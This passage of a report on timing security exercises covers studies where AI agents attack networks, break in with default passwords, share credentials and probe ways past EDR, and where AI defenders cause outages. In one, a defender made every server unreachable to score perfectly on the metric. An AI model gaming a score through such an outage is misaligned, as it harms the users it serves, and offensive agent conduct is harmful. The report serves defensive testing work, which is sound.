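For each attacker action, testers should record when the attacker took it, when its log arrived, when an alert appeared, when someone opened the alert, when someone decided what to do, and when containment took effect. The gaps between these times show where the defenders lost minutes, which an average over the whole exercise can hide. Testers also need their own record of the attack, because security products don't always log what they blocked or when. One run is rarely enough, since even a weak defence sometimes succeeds.

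### Six timestamps for each action

The table applies this scheme to the password theft in the wholesaler's Saturday-night run, in which the on-call manager was slow to answer the phone. Times are in minutes and seconds from the start of the attack. The arrival of the log and the opening of the alert are new details.

| Timestamp | What has happened | Time | Delay since previous | Likely cause of a long delay |
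|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | The attacker steals the password | 15:00 | – | – |
| Log received | The monitoring system has a record of the theft | 15:30 | 0:30 | Slow delivery of logs |
| Alert raised | A detection rule flags the record | 17:00 | 1:30 | Rules that run on a schedule |
| Alert opened | An analyst starts reading | 20:00 | 3:00 | Too few staff or too many alerts |
| Decision made | Someone with authority orders containment | 46:00 | 26:00 | Unclear evidence or slow approval |
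| Containment effective | The attacker can no longer use the account | 49:00 | 3:00 | Slow cloud services or a failed command |

Measured from the theft, time to detect is 2 minutes and time to contain is 34. If one person recommends an action and another approves it, testers should record both times. Here the analyst had decided by 22 minutes and spent the rest of the delay waiting for the manager.

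Missing timestamps can also help locate faults in detection. If no log arrived, the machine may not be sending its records. If the log arrived but triggered no alert, the organisation needs a better detection rule. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) suggests that defenders search all their logs for the attack steps they missed, which would show which of these two faults occurred.

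Testers should also record what staff decided. Paganini reports that staff at the government services organisation reviewed alerts about red team activity, could not identify the system's owner or function, and dismissed the activity as a false alarm. If testers had measured only the time until someone opened the alert, they would have counted this as a success.

Timing each stage of the response separately shows which improvement would save the most time. *IoTEdu* (2025) describes a system that automatically blocks attackers on a university network. In ten tests, it took an average of 12.1 seconds to detect an attack, 16.8 seconds to process the detection and 1 second to apply the block. The attacker kept access for another 1.4 seconds. Removing the processing delay would have saved more time than making detection instant. The four intervals add up to 31.3 seconds, although the paper gives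 a total of 28.6. Intervals calculated from one set of timestamps always add up to the total, so testers can catch such discrepancies before they publish.

### "Time to detect" has several meanings

Security companies use the same name for different intervals. In the wholesaler's run, "time to detect" could be 2, 3, 7 or 17 minutes:

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
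| Adobe | The action that should cause an alert | Responders receive the alert | 2 min |
| Contrast Security | The alert appears | An analyst opens it | 3 min |
| Donohue | The attacker's action | An analyst confirms the threat | 7 min |
| Microsoft | The first activity in the incident | The system creates the incident | 17 min |

The first definition comes from Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact*, which describes how the software company's red team times its defenders. Donohue's *Cybersecurity metrics that matter (and how to measure them)* explains the measurements used at Red Canary, which detects threats for its customers. The Microsoft definition comes from a training exercise, and its figure of 17 minutes is based on counting the program that started the attack as part of the incident.

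Contrast Security's *4.3 Metrics That Actually Matter* leaves out the time before an alert appears, so a SOC could score well even if its alerts appeared hours late. Its best performance level allows almost 15 minutes to open an alert and almost 10 more to decide what to do. A SOC that barely met both limits would have about 4 minutes left of CrowdStrike's 29-minute average breakout time, even if the alert appeared at the moment of first access.

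Containment time has the same problem. Adobe starts the clock at the alert, which gives 32 minutes for the wholesaler's run. Starting at the password theft gives 34 minutes, and starting at the beginning of the attack gives 49. Adobe also measures time to eviction, which ends when the defenders have removed every way for the attacker to get back in. Eviction can take days, so a fast exercise should report it separately.

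### Clocks and scheduled rules

All six timestamps need to come from synchronised clocks. If the clerk's laptop runs 90 seconds fast, it records the theft at 16:30, and a two-minute detection appears to take 30 seconds. The log also seems to arrive a minute before the theft, which reveals the mistake. A 90-second error hardly matters in an exercise that lasts for months, but here it cuts the measured detection time by three quarters.

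A timestamp error can also delay the alert itself. Google Cloud's *Understand rule detection delays* gives the example of an event at 10:00 in New York whose log arrives five minutes later without a time zone. Google's monitoring system reads the time as UTC, the international standard, and treats the log as five hours late. As a result, the detection rule may not examine the log until a later check.

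Testers should record every time in UTC. Before and after each run, they can trigger a harmless event that several systems log, then compare the timestamps. The comparison should include the testers' own machines and the ticketing system where analysts record their decisions.

Even with perfect clocks, some alerts wait for a scheduled check. In Google's system, a rule that examines single events usually produces an alert within 5 minutes of the log's arrival. Rules that combine several events run every 10 minutes or every hour, and those that compare events over longer periods run less often. Rules that combine events are well suited to catching an AI agent that probes many machines at once, but an hourly rule could easily alert after the attacker has moved on.

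Microsoft Sentinel, another monitoring system, has similar delays. Its scheduled rules wait five minutes for late logs, while its near-real-time rules run every minute with a two-minute delay, according to Microsoft. Each customer can have only 50 of the faster rules, so a SOC has to choose which attacker actions to cover with them.

A late log can prevent an alert altogether. Suppose a rule runs every five minutes and searches the previous five minutes of events. If an event happens at 10:04 but its log arrives at 10:06, the 10:05 check misses it. By 10:10 the event is six minutes old, so the next check misses it too. Microsoft describes this problem and recommends measuring the normal delay for each type of log.

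Google's system reruns some rules about four hours later, and optionally after 30 hours, to include late information. According to Google Cloud's *Understand rule replays and MTTD*, an alert from one of these reruns has an event time, when the attack happened, and a created time, when the system produced the alert. A tester who used the event time would record instant detection, even though the alert came about four hours after the attack.

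### How an average hides the delay that mattered

Suppose the five-stage fast attack from earlier, which lasts 54 minutes, hits a SOC that needs 45 minutes from alert to containment. If every stage causes an alert, and four alerts take 2 minutes to appear and one takes 20, the average time to detect is 5.6 minutes whichever alert is late.

| Late alert | Average time to detect | Time left at the first-access alert | Result |
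|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft, the last stage | 5.6 min | 52 min | Contained |
| First access | 5.6 min | 34 min | Data lost |

When the first-access alert is late, the alert for credential theft leaves only 40 minutes, which is also too little. The median is 2 minutes in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the problem either.

When CISA tested a water utility, three employees clicked malicious links, and the SOC isolated their workstations after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to eWEEK's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The average is just under 11 minutes, but an attacker who needed 15 minutes to leave a workstation would have escaped from the third. The article does not state whether the clock started at the click, when the malicious program ran or when the alert appeared.

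Missed actions distort averages even more, because they have no detection time and are left out. A SOC that detects only one action in ten, but does so within a minute, has an average detection time of one minute. CISA (2023) describes a three-month test in 2022 in which the red team deliberately tried to provoke a response, and the organisation still didn't detect it. With no detection time to average, the useful result was the number of missed actions.

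Repeated actions also need separate treatment. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) tested software that repairs systems during an attack. The software detected the first attack step in 3 to 4 seconds on average, but it suppresses some repeated alerts, which makes the times for later steps less precise. The paper therefore uses only the first-step times in its later calculations.

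Donohue suggests counting how often detection takes longer than a set limit. This works well for fast exercises because they already have deadlines to use as limits. The wholesaler contained its Saturday attack 20 minutes after the 29-minute deadline and 23 minutes before the 72-minute one. The directors can learn more from those two margins than from an average. The report should still list the timestamp of every action so readers can apply a different deadline.

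### What Horizon3.ai found when it timed Microsoft's defences

Security products keep records to help analysts investigate, and these records can mislead someone who uses them to time an attack. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) documents several ways this can happen. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, the automated penetration testing tool used as the attacker. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that organisations need to test their defences.

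The study used an enlarged version of the GOAD practice network, with seven Windows machines and one Linux machine. Microsoft Defender XDR, a product that includes EDR, protected them. Over nine days in May 2026, NodeZero ran 20 penetration tests, each lasting about one to two hours, and recorded 2,388 events. Four tests measured a baseline, and the other 16 followed changes to the defences that two language models had chosen.

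#### Blocks that seemed to be many minutes out

The models mostly used two of Defender's blocking rules. One is meant to stop programs from stealing credentials held in memory, and the other stops programs that an attacker starts through remote administration tools. Neither rule logged a block within a minute of a matching NodeZero action. The median time between a block and its matching action was between 8 and 24 minutes.

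These differences don't measure reaction times. According to Microsoft's *Monitor attack surface reduction (ASR) rule activity*, the log shows each process only once an hour, with the time of its first event. If a process triggers a rule at 10:05 and again during an attack at 10:25, the log contains only the 10:05 event. Even if the second block was immediate, the logged time would differ from the time of the attack by 20 minutes.

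The hourly limit explains only part of the result. The credential rule fired 55 times while NodeZero made 370 attempts to steal credentials, and it mostly reacted to harmless Windows activity. The paper attributes 69% of these events to one Windows process in one passage and 89% in another, but concludes in both that the rule reacted mainly to the wrong programs. The remote administration rule fired 47 times, compared with 66 attacker actions, and many of its events did involve processes that NodeZero had started.

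Neither rule recorded a block within a minute of the attack. The credential rule seems to have missed most of what it was meant to stop, while the other rule may have worked better than it appears from its log. To tell these two cases apart, a tester would have to check which program caused each event.

NodeZero's records provided another check. In 15 cases, a NodeZero program reached its target but something prevented it from running. Defender's log had a matching block within five minutes in 13 of those cases and none in the other two. Prinos and Brush report that 13% of interventions were missing from the log, but with only 15 events, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%.

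#### The same settings, nine times as many containment events

Defender can also contain a user account automatically by blocking its access to other machines. Prinos and Brush report 111 containment events in one starting test on 18 May and 991 in another on 20 May, though the lab and settings were the same.

The reason for the rise is unclear. Microsoft may have changed the product, since new types of containment event appeared in the same period. But the researchers did not fully clear Defender's old alerts and risk scores between runs until after these two sets of tests, so leftover data could also explain the rise. Even the order of the two tests is uncertain, because the paper's results table lists the one with 991 events in the first set and the one with 111 in the second.

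Cleaning up did not remove the variation. In the last set of tests, one model left the defences effectively unchanged, yet containment events rose from 71 to 924 between two runs. An organisation that had bought a new security tool between those runs might have credited it with a thirteenfold improvement.

Leftovers from earlier attacks had an even stronger effect in early trials. Old alerts raised the machines' risk scores, so Defender responded to the next attacks by containing accounts, isolating machines and stopping NodeZero's actions. Several runs in a row produced almost no data. Much of the defences' speed in those runs came from the raised risk scores, so anyone who saw only those runs might have overrated the defences.

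Defender also took action to contain essentially only the account from which NodeZero began to spread. It did not contain other accounts, including administrators' accounts that NodeZero had used. The results might therefore have been quite different if NodeZero had started from another account.

The study covers one product in one small lab without a SOC, and the researchers had switched off Defender's cloud-based protection to reduce variation, so it can't show how quickly a normal Defender installation stops an attack. It is much better evidence that identical tests can give very different results, and that defenders may not be able to tell why from their own log.

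### What testers should record

#### The attack as the attacker saw it

The testers' log records the time of each action and whether it worked. Testers also need the log to determine when containment took effect, because a security product may report success before the attacker has lost access. The attacker's program can send a harmless check every few seconds to see whether it still has access. If no later check works, containment took effect between the last successful check and the first failed one. If testers check only every five minutes, they can't measure the time of containment more precisely than that.

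An attack tool's command can fail because of a typing error or a broken connection. Testers should therefore credit the defenders with a block only if the defenders' records or a repeat attempt supports it.

#### The state of the defences

On a cyber range, testers can restore every machine and clear the security product's alerts, isolations and risk scores before each run. Restoring the machines alone is not enough if the product stores its history in the cloud. Prinos and Brush had to release contained users by hand because Defender offered no automatic way to do it.

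A company testing on its live network can't clear its open alerts before a test, because some may be real. Its testers should record the open alerts, isolated machines, risk scores, product versions and active rules just before the attack starts. If the first run begins with no open alerts and the second begins with three about the same laptop, they should note this beside the two times in the report.

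#### Software and people separately

In the runs where Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the settings, the blocking rules produced 30 of the 1,624 recorded blocks, or just under 2%, and Defender's automatic containment produced the rest. Reporting only the total would have credited the model with blocks that Defender made automatically.

Suppose that a SOC's software isolates a laptop within one minute in four runs. In a fifth run, the attack starts on a server that the software doesn't cover, and people take 46 minutes to contain it. The average is about 10 minutes, which isn't close to either the software's response time or the people's. For each attacker action, the report should state whether software, a person or one of the test's own limits stopped it.

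If security software contains every attack, the exercise doesn't measure how quickly analysts respond. The organizers can still measure this, without switching off any protection, by giving the analysts a realistic alert about a prepared laptop, as described earlier.

### How many runs are enough?

One contained attack proves very little. A SOC that contains only 5% of attacks would still pass a single test one time in twenty. To work out what a perfect series of results rules out, suppose that each attack succeeds with probability p and that the runs are independent. The chance that all n attacks fail is

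(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate that fits the results, by the usual 95% standard, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound. If the true compromise rate were any higher, a perfect series would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Runs without a compromise | Compromise rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
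| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even after ten runs without a compromise, an attacker might succeed up to about a quarter of the time. If one of the ten attacks had succeeded, that upper bound would be 39%. The wholesaler plans only three fast runs with a single path, so even if it stopped all three, most such attacks could still succeed.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound when an attacker succeeds every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts on Zero Energy, which implies a success rate of at least 78% there.

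Few organisations can run 59 exercises, but small tests are still worth running because a failure can be very informative. Suppose a supplier promises to contain 99% of fast attacks. If that were true, the chance of at least one failure in three runs would be only about 3%, so a single failure is a good reason to doubt the promise. The timestamps also show what caused the failure, even though three runs are far too few to estimate how often it would happen.

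Testers can repeat some parts of the response much more easily than a whole exercise. They could disable a test account 50 times and measure how long it keeps working in each cloud service. They can replay one harmless action to see how long the alert takes to appear. Human decisions are harder to repeat, so most full exercises should measure those decisions on different shifts.

### Why repeated runs are not independent

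The bounds are valid only if one run has no effect on the next and the conditions vary as they would in real attacks. Neither is likely when the same defenders face several attacks in a month. After the first attack, an analyst may recognise the testers' program, write a rule that catches it or watch the clerk's laptop more closely. The security software can change its behaviour too, as Defender did when old alerts raised its risk scores.

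Ten runs against the same two analysts on one night would mostly show how those analysts perform. A common statistical approximation for the number of independent runs that would give as much information is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between any two results. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.2, the answer is about 3.6. The upper bound after ten successes would then be roughly half instead of 26%. Nobody will know the correlation for a particular SOC, but the example shows how much even a modest one matters.

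The order of the results also matters because defenders learn from each run. If they lose the first run and win the next nine, their 90% success rate is a poor forecast of how they would handle an unfamiliar attack. The first run is the closest to an unfamiliar attack, though it is only one result. The report should list the runs in order and state what the defenders changed between them.

Testers can find out what the defenders learned by following the last planned run with an attack that uses the same techniques but different programs, accounts and machines. If the SOC catches the old version and misses the new one, it has probably learned to recognise the test. The federal agency in SILENTSHIELD had this problem after years of exercises with its own red teams.

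Comparisons over several years also have to account for changes in the difficulty of the attacks. Adobe's red team scores the difficulty of each stage of an attack from 1 to 5, based on the type of exploit, the tools, the skill required and the time it takes. Including time can mislead now that an AI agent can finish the same stage much sooner than a person. Testers who use such a score should record speed separately, so that a faster attacker doesn't make an attack look easier to stop.

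## What do fast exercises reveal about detection and response?

Strong passwords, barriers inside the network and a response that cut off the right accounts mattered more than quick detection in the few published tests that set AI-driven attackers against active defenders. Quick detection rarely decided the result. The evidence is thin because most of these defenders were AI agents on cyber ranges. No published exercise appears to have timed a company's own SOC against an AI-driven attacker.

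### AI attackers against AI defenders

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test, which consisted of 20 attacks on two cyber ranges, with AI agents on both sides. Each run lasted about six hours. The attacker always used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, and imitated one of five state-backed hacking groups. The defender used either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller one that customers can run on their own computers. In both cases, the defender had administrators' passwords, monitoring tools and a 30-minute head start.

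The enterprise range imitated a technology company with about 20 machines. The military range, taken from a military intelligence exercise, imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines between them.

| Range | Defender | Result of five runs | Machines lost per run | Time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | All compromised | 2 to 8, average 4.6 | 21 min to 2 h, one never |
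| Enterprise | alias2-mini | All compromised | 6 to 12, average 9.8 | 8 min to 2 h, two never |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | All held | 0 | 10 to 90 min |
| Military | alias2-mini | Four held, one stalemate | 0 in four runs, 2 in one | 16 min in one run, one never, three without a figure |

The difference between the ranges is slightly less clear than the results suggest. The study defines a compromise as control of the domain or of at least three machines, but it counted one enterprise run as a win for the attacker even though the attacker took only two firewalls. In one military run, the attacker also took two machines, after the defender's session had ended, and the study counted this as a successful defence.

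In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker took over the tool that the defenders used to manage and investigate their machines. The tool still had its factory password. Whoever controls it can run commands on the machines it manages, and this looks like normal administration. Balassone and colleagues consider changing factory passwords on security tools the most effective defensive action in the study. An organisation can check those passwords in an afternoon, without paying for an exercise.

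Detection times were a poor guide to the outcome. The fastest detection, at 8 minutes, came in the run where the defender lost all 12 machines. On the military range, one defender lost nothing even though it never noticed an attacker that made more than 80,000 password guesses.

Some defenders also made matters worse. One ran a script to secure the company's workstations and left a readable password in a temporary folder, where the attacker found it. Others changed their login settings and locked themselves out.

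### Did the network or the defender decide the result?

Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout alone determined who won. Their earlier work, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, gives this some support. The same attacker model took over the enterprise range in 4 hours 11 minutes when nobody defended it. The military range took about 48 hours, spread over several sessions.

But those 48 hours also make the ten military results less impressive, because the attackers in the later study had about five and a half hours each and would probably have failed to take the whole range even with no defender.

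The defenders seem to have made a difference. On the military range, the attacker took three to eight machines in undefended sessions of about 4 to 11 hours, while nine of the ten defended runs lost none. On the enterprise range, the stronger defender lost fewer than half as many machines as the weaker one. Most likely, the network determined how far an attacker could get in one session, and the defender reduced the number of machines lost.

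The ranges differed in login security as well as layout. The enterprise network had factory passwords and passwords reused across services, while the military network had stronger passwords and limits on repeated logins. To separate the effects of layout and login security, researchers would also need to test a divided network with weak passwords and an undivided one with strong passwords.

The study's researchers have a commercial interest in its results. Most work for Alias Robotics, which makes the attacking agents and alias2-mini, and one works for the company that supplies the ranges. The paper declares no competing interests. Its claim that alias2-mini matched the larger model "strategically" deserves particular caution, because alias2-mini lost more than twice as many machines on the enterprise range.

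### Exercises with people on the defending side

People have defended against AI-driven attackers mainly in competitions. In April 2026, professional attackers, some of them directing AI agents, spent two days attacking networks defended by ten US student teams. An eleventh team, made up of up to 32 Claude agents, finished seventh, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). While one attacker was at lunch, his agent noticed that the AI team had installed new software. The agent found the default password, broke in and shared the password with other agents.

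*Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026), a personal blog post by qweary, one of the attackers, describes the contest against a student team. The attackers controlled the team's whole domain within 15 minutes. By qweary's account, the students recovered well, restoring services several times and twice forcing qweary to replace a forged credential, but they never contained the intrusion. They did not finish the reset that would have made such credentials useless, and the last one still worked on the second day.

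In October 2026, corporate SOC teams took part in Standoff, an exercise run by the Russian security company Positive Technologies. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*, reports that the teams spent eight hours investigating attacks by people and AI agents, and had to work out which was which. The organisers scored the investigations and the potential damage to a virtual business. Antipov gives no containment times, so we can't tell from his article whether the teams could have stopped the agents.

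According to *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026), the exercise added AI agents in November 2026. It trains people in offensive operations, so it is unlikely to fill this gap.

The best recent evidence about real SOCs comes from CISA's paired exercises, in which human testers attacked a water utility and a government services organisation. CISA used nearly identical methods at both, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026).

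IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) explains much of the difference between how a utility and a government services organisation responded. The utility's staff acted on an alert rated only medium. The government services organisation had several SOCs with different endpoint products, and the teams couldn't see each other's consoles. The red team still compromised the utility's domain because a configuration file contained a service account's password in plain text.

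These exercises can't show how much worse a SOC performs when the attacker speeds up.

### How to read the result of an exercise

An exercise report should state how each attack path ended, because the repair depends on it.

| Outcome | Weakness it may point to | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | The SOC has not had to respond | Check whether the failed attempts raised alerts, then start a run further inside |
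| Contained by software | Some machines or accounts lack this protection | Extend the coverage and test the analysts separately |
| Contained by people in time | The margin was small or depended on one person | Shorten the slowest step and repeat the attack on another shift |
| Detected too late | Alerts, approval or containment took too long, or the network let the attacker move too easily | Repair the longest delay and add barriers inside the network |
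| Never detected | Logs or detection rules are missing | Collect the logs, write the rules and check them through purple teaming |

An attack can be prevented without being detected, as happened with the 80,000 password guesses on the military range. The SOC still needs a rule for repeated failed logins, because without one it will get no warning if an attacker eventually guesses correctly.

An alert that nobody acts on counts as "detected too late". At the government services organisation, more detection rules would mostly have added to the false alarms. CISA recommended establishing a baseline of normal activity so that staff can filter alerts.

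In the run with detection after 8 minutes, the defender knew about the attack early and still lost everything, so faster alerts would not have fixed the problem. A team with this result should rehearse its response, including how to remove an attacker who controls the security tools.

One intrusion can also have several outcomes. At the water utility, a single "pass" or "fail" would have hidden either the good response or the exposed password.

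### Automated containment and its costs

Automated containment is the obvious remedy when people respond too slowly. ReliaQuest reports containment in minutes instead of hours, and *IoTEdu* reports about half a minute, but neither source compares the same SOC facing the same attack with and without automation. That comparison would need many runs, because Horizon3.ai found that identical tests can give very different results.

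Exercises also need to measure more than speed, because software can isolate the wrong machine. In one test in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an AI defender with full control of a 30-machine network reduced the number of files the attacker captured from 20 to none by making every server unreachable. The score counted only captured files, so the defender got a perfect score despite the complete outage.

#### What wrong isolation can cost

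*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off. An automated tool that was not a language model attacked a network of 37 virtual machines for two hours at a time. Simulated employees sent email and opened files, which caused false alerts. The defenders could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

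Each machine had separate values for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The penalty included a machine's confidentiality and integrity values while the attacker controlled it, its availability value while a defender had it shut down, and half its availability value while a defender blocked its traffic. A lower total penalty is better. The tool explored widely in the broad attack and kept to the quickest route to the payroll machine in the narrow one.

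| Defender | Broad attack: total cost | Of which, from defence | Narrow attack: total cost | Of which, from defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Software that acts on every alert | 12,157 | 10,107 | 9,525 | 8,046 |
| Best trained software | 8,597 | 5,565 | 5,812 | 4,157 |
| People | 2,875 | 1,069 | 2,956 | 815 |

In both attacks, acting on every alert had a higher total cost than doing nothing. The defender software stopped most of the damage from the broad attack, but it disrupted so much work that the total was still higher. False alerts were a large part of the problem. In the narrow attack, the simulated employees roughly doubled the defender's cost, from 4,721 to 9,525.

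These results depend heavily on the value of keeping machines running. Suppose that damage from the attacker is *w* times as serious as the researchers assumed. Acting on every alert then costs the same as doing nothing when

broad attack: 10,875*w* = 2,050*w* + 10,107, so *w* ≈ 1.15

narrow attack: 2,883*w* = 1,479*w* + 8,046, so *w* ≈ 5.7

A company that expects ransomware to spread through its whole network could therefore reasonably accept isolating many systems by mistake. The same policy would do more harm than the attack if an intruder would reach only a few unimportant machines.

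The human defenders' low costs don't show that manual response is fast enough. Only five people took part, they knew their task was to stop an attack, and the attacker needed about two hours to reach its goals. A faster attacker would have left them less time to rule out false alerts. The software was also at a disadvantage, because defenders had no command to restore a machine after a mistake.

#### Approving some actions in advance

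An organisation can let software take a few actions immediately and leave the rest to people. The best actions to automate are easy to reverse and affect one person at a time.

Suppose software at the furniture wholesaler wrongly isolates three laptops a week, and an analyst restores each one after 20 minutes. The company loses an hour of work a week. If the software wrongly isolated an order system that 100 employees depended on, the same 20 minutes would lose the company more than 33 hours of work. The company could therefore let the software isolate laptops automatically but require a person's approval for servers, even if the alerts for both were equally reliable.

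People should also check the exact steps beforehand. Balassone and colleagues prefer tested playbooks and warn that AI defenders writing new security scripts during an attack can create more risk than they remove. Their 20 runs didn't compare the two methods, but the lockouts and the exposed password are good reasons for caution.

The report on every fast exercise should list the machines and accounts that defenders cut off even though the attacker did not control them, and how long each took to restore. One run could include harmless activity that resembles an attack on an important server, to test whether an intruder could use the company's own containment software to cause an outage.

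### Can decoys give earlier warning?

A decoy is an account, file or machine that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. This should make its alerts more reliable than those about normal accounts. It can raise an alert immediately, however fast the attacker moves.

The time left after that alert still depends on the attacker's speed. In the earlier five-stage example, an alert during lateral movement leaves 34 minutes to stop the fast attacker. Suppose the company adds a decoy server that the attacker touches at the start of that stage half the time. A SOC with a 30-minute response would then stop 89.5% of fast attacks instead of 79%. A SOC that needs 45 minutes would still stop only 30%. To stop more, it would need a decoy that attackers reach earlier, or a pre-approved action that isolates the source as soon as someone touches the decoy.

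Decoys could work particularly well against AI agents, because agents tend to search widely. The 20 attacks in *Synthetic APTs* all began with network scans and password guessing, so a well-placed decoy machine would probably have detected some of them. An attacker who already has a valid account and knows where the data is might never connect to a decoy.

There is little direct evidence. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommend decoys designed to attract AI agents. They also say that almost nothing is known about how offensive agents behave, and ask governments and philanthropists to fund research. The agent that attacked Amazon's honeypot in under 13 minutes shows that a decoy on the internet can attract an agent, but not that a decoy inside a company would warn defenders in time.

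A company can test this itself at little cost. The control team should place the decoys before the exercise and keep their locations from the testers. A directed agent that chooses its own route is a better test of whether the decoys are convincing and well placed than a fixed script, which touches a decoy only if its author included one in its route.

### What can't an exercise reveal?

#### Paths that nobody tried

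An exercise tests only the paths the attacker takes, and several simulated attackers may take nearly the same one. Balassone and colleagues gave their agents the identities of five different threat groups, but all of them used the same opening techniques. The agents shared a model and a set of tools, which probably affected their choice of techniques more than the group identities did. An organisation that pays for simulations of five threat groups could therefore be testing its defences against much the same attack five times.

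The report should name the important systems and entry points that the testers did not test. Using a different model, a human tester or another starting account would broaden the next exercise more than giving the same agent a new identity.

#### More patient or skilled attackers

None of the attackers in *Synthetic APTs* got in through phishing, used custom malware, or tried to destroy evidence of its actions. Most defenders noticed them through scans and failed logins, which a quieter intruder could avoid. The defenders also had half an hour to prepare, while a real SOC may start looking only after an intruder has been inside for weeks.

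A real attack by an AI agent can be just as noisy. Sophos describes one that its existing detections caught, and says the same signals reveal human and AI intruders. But it also found an attacker using a dozen AI agents to test ways past EDR. Defenders who catch one agent with ordinary tools could still miss another whose operator has practiced evading their security product.

Fast runs reveal even less about patience, which takes a long exercise like CISA's SILENTSHIELD to test.

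#### How staff behave when they suspect a test

Competitors at Standoff and in the student contest knew that attackers were coming, so they may have noticed and believed alerts sooner than SOC analysts would on an ordinary night. Analysts who assume that the red team is responsible for an alert may also respond more slowly, leaving it until morning or hesitating to isolate a machine for what seems to be only an exercise.

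The control team can't remove this effect, but it can record when someone first mentions a possible test. The report can then describe the response before and after that moment separately. Analysts don't always voice their suspicions, so each should be asked in the debriefing when they began to suspect a test and what they did differently as a result.
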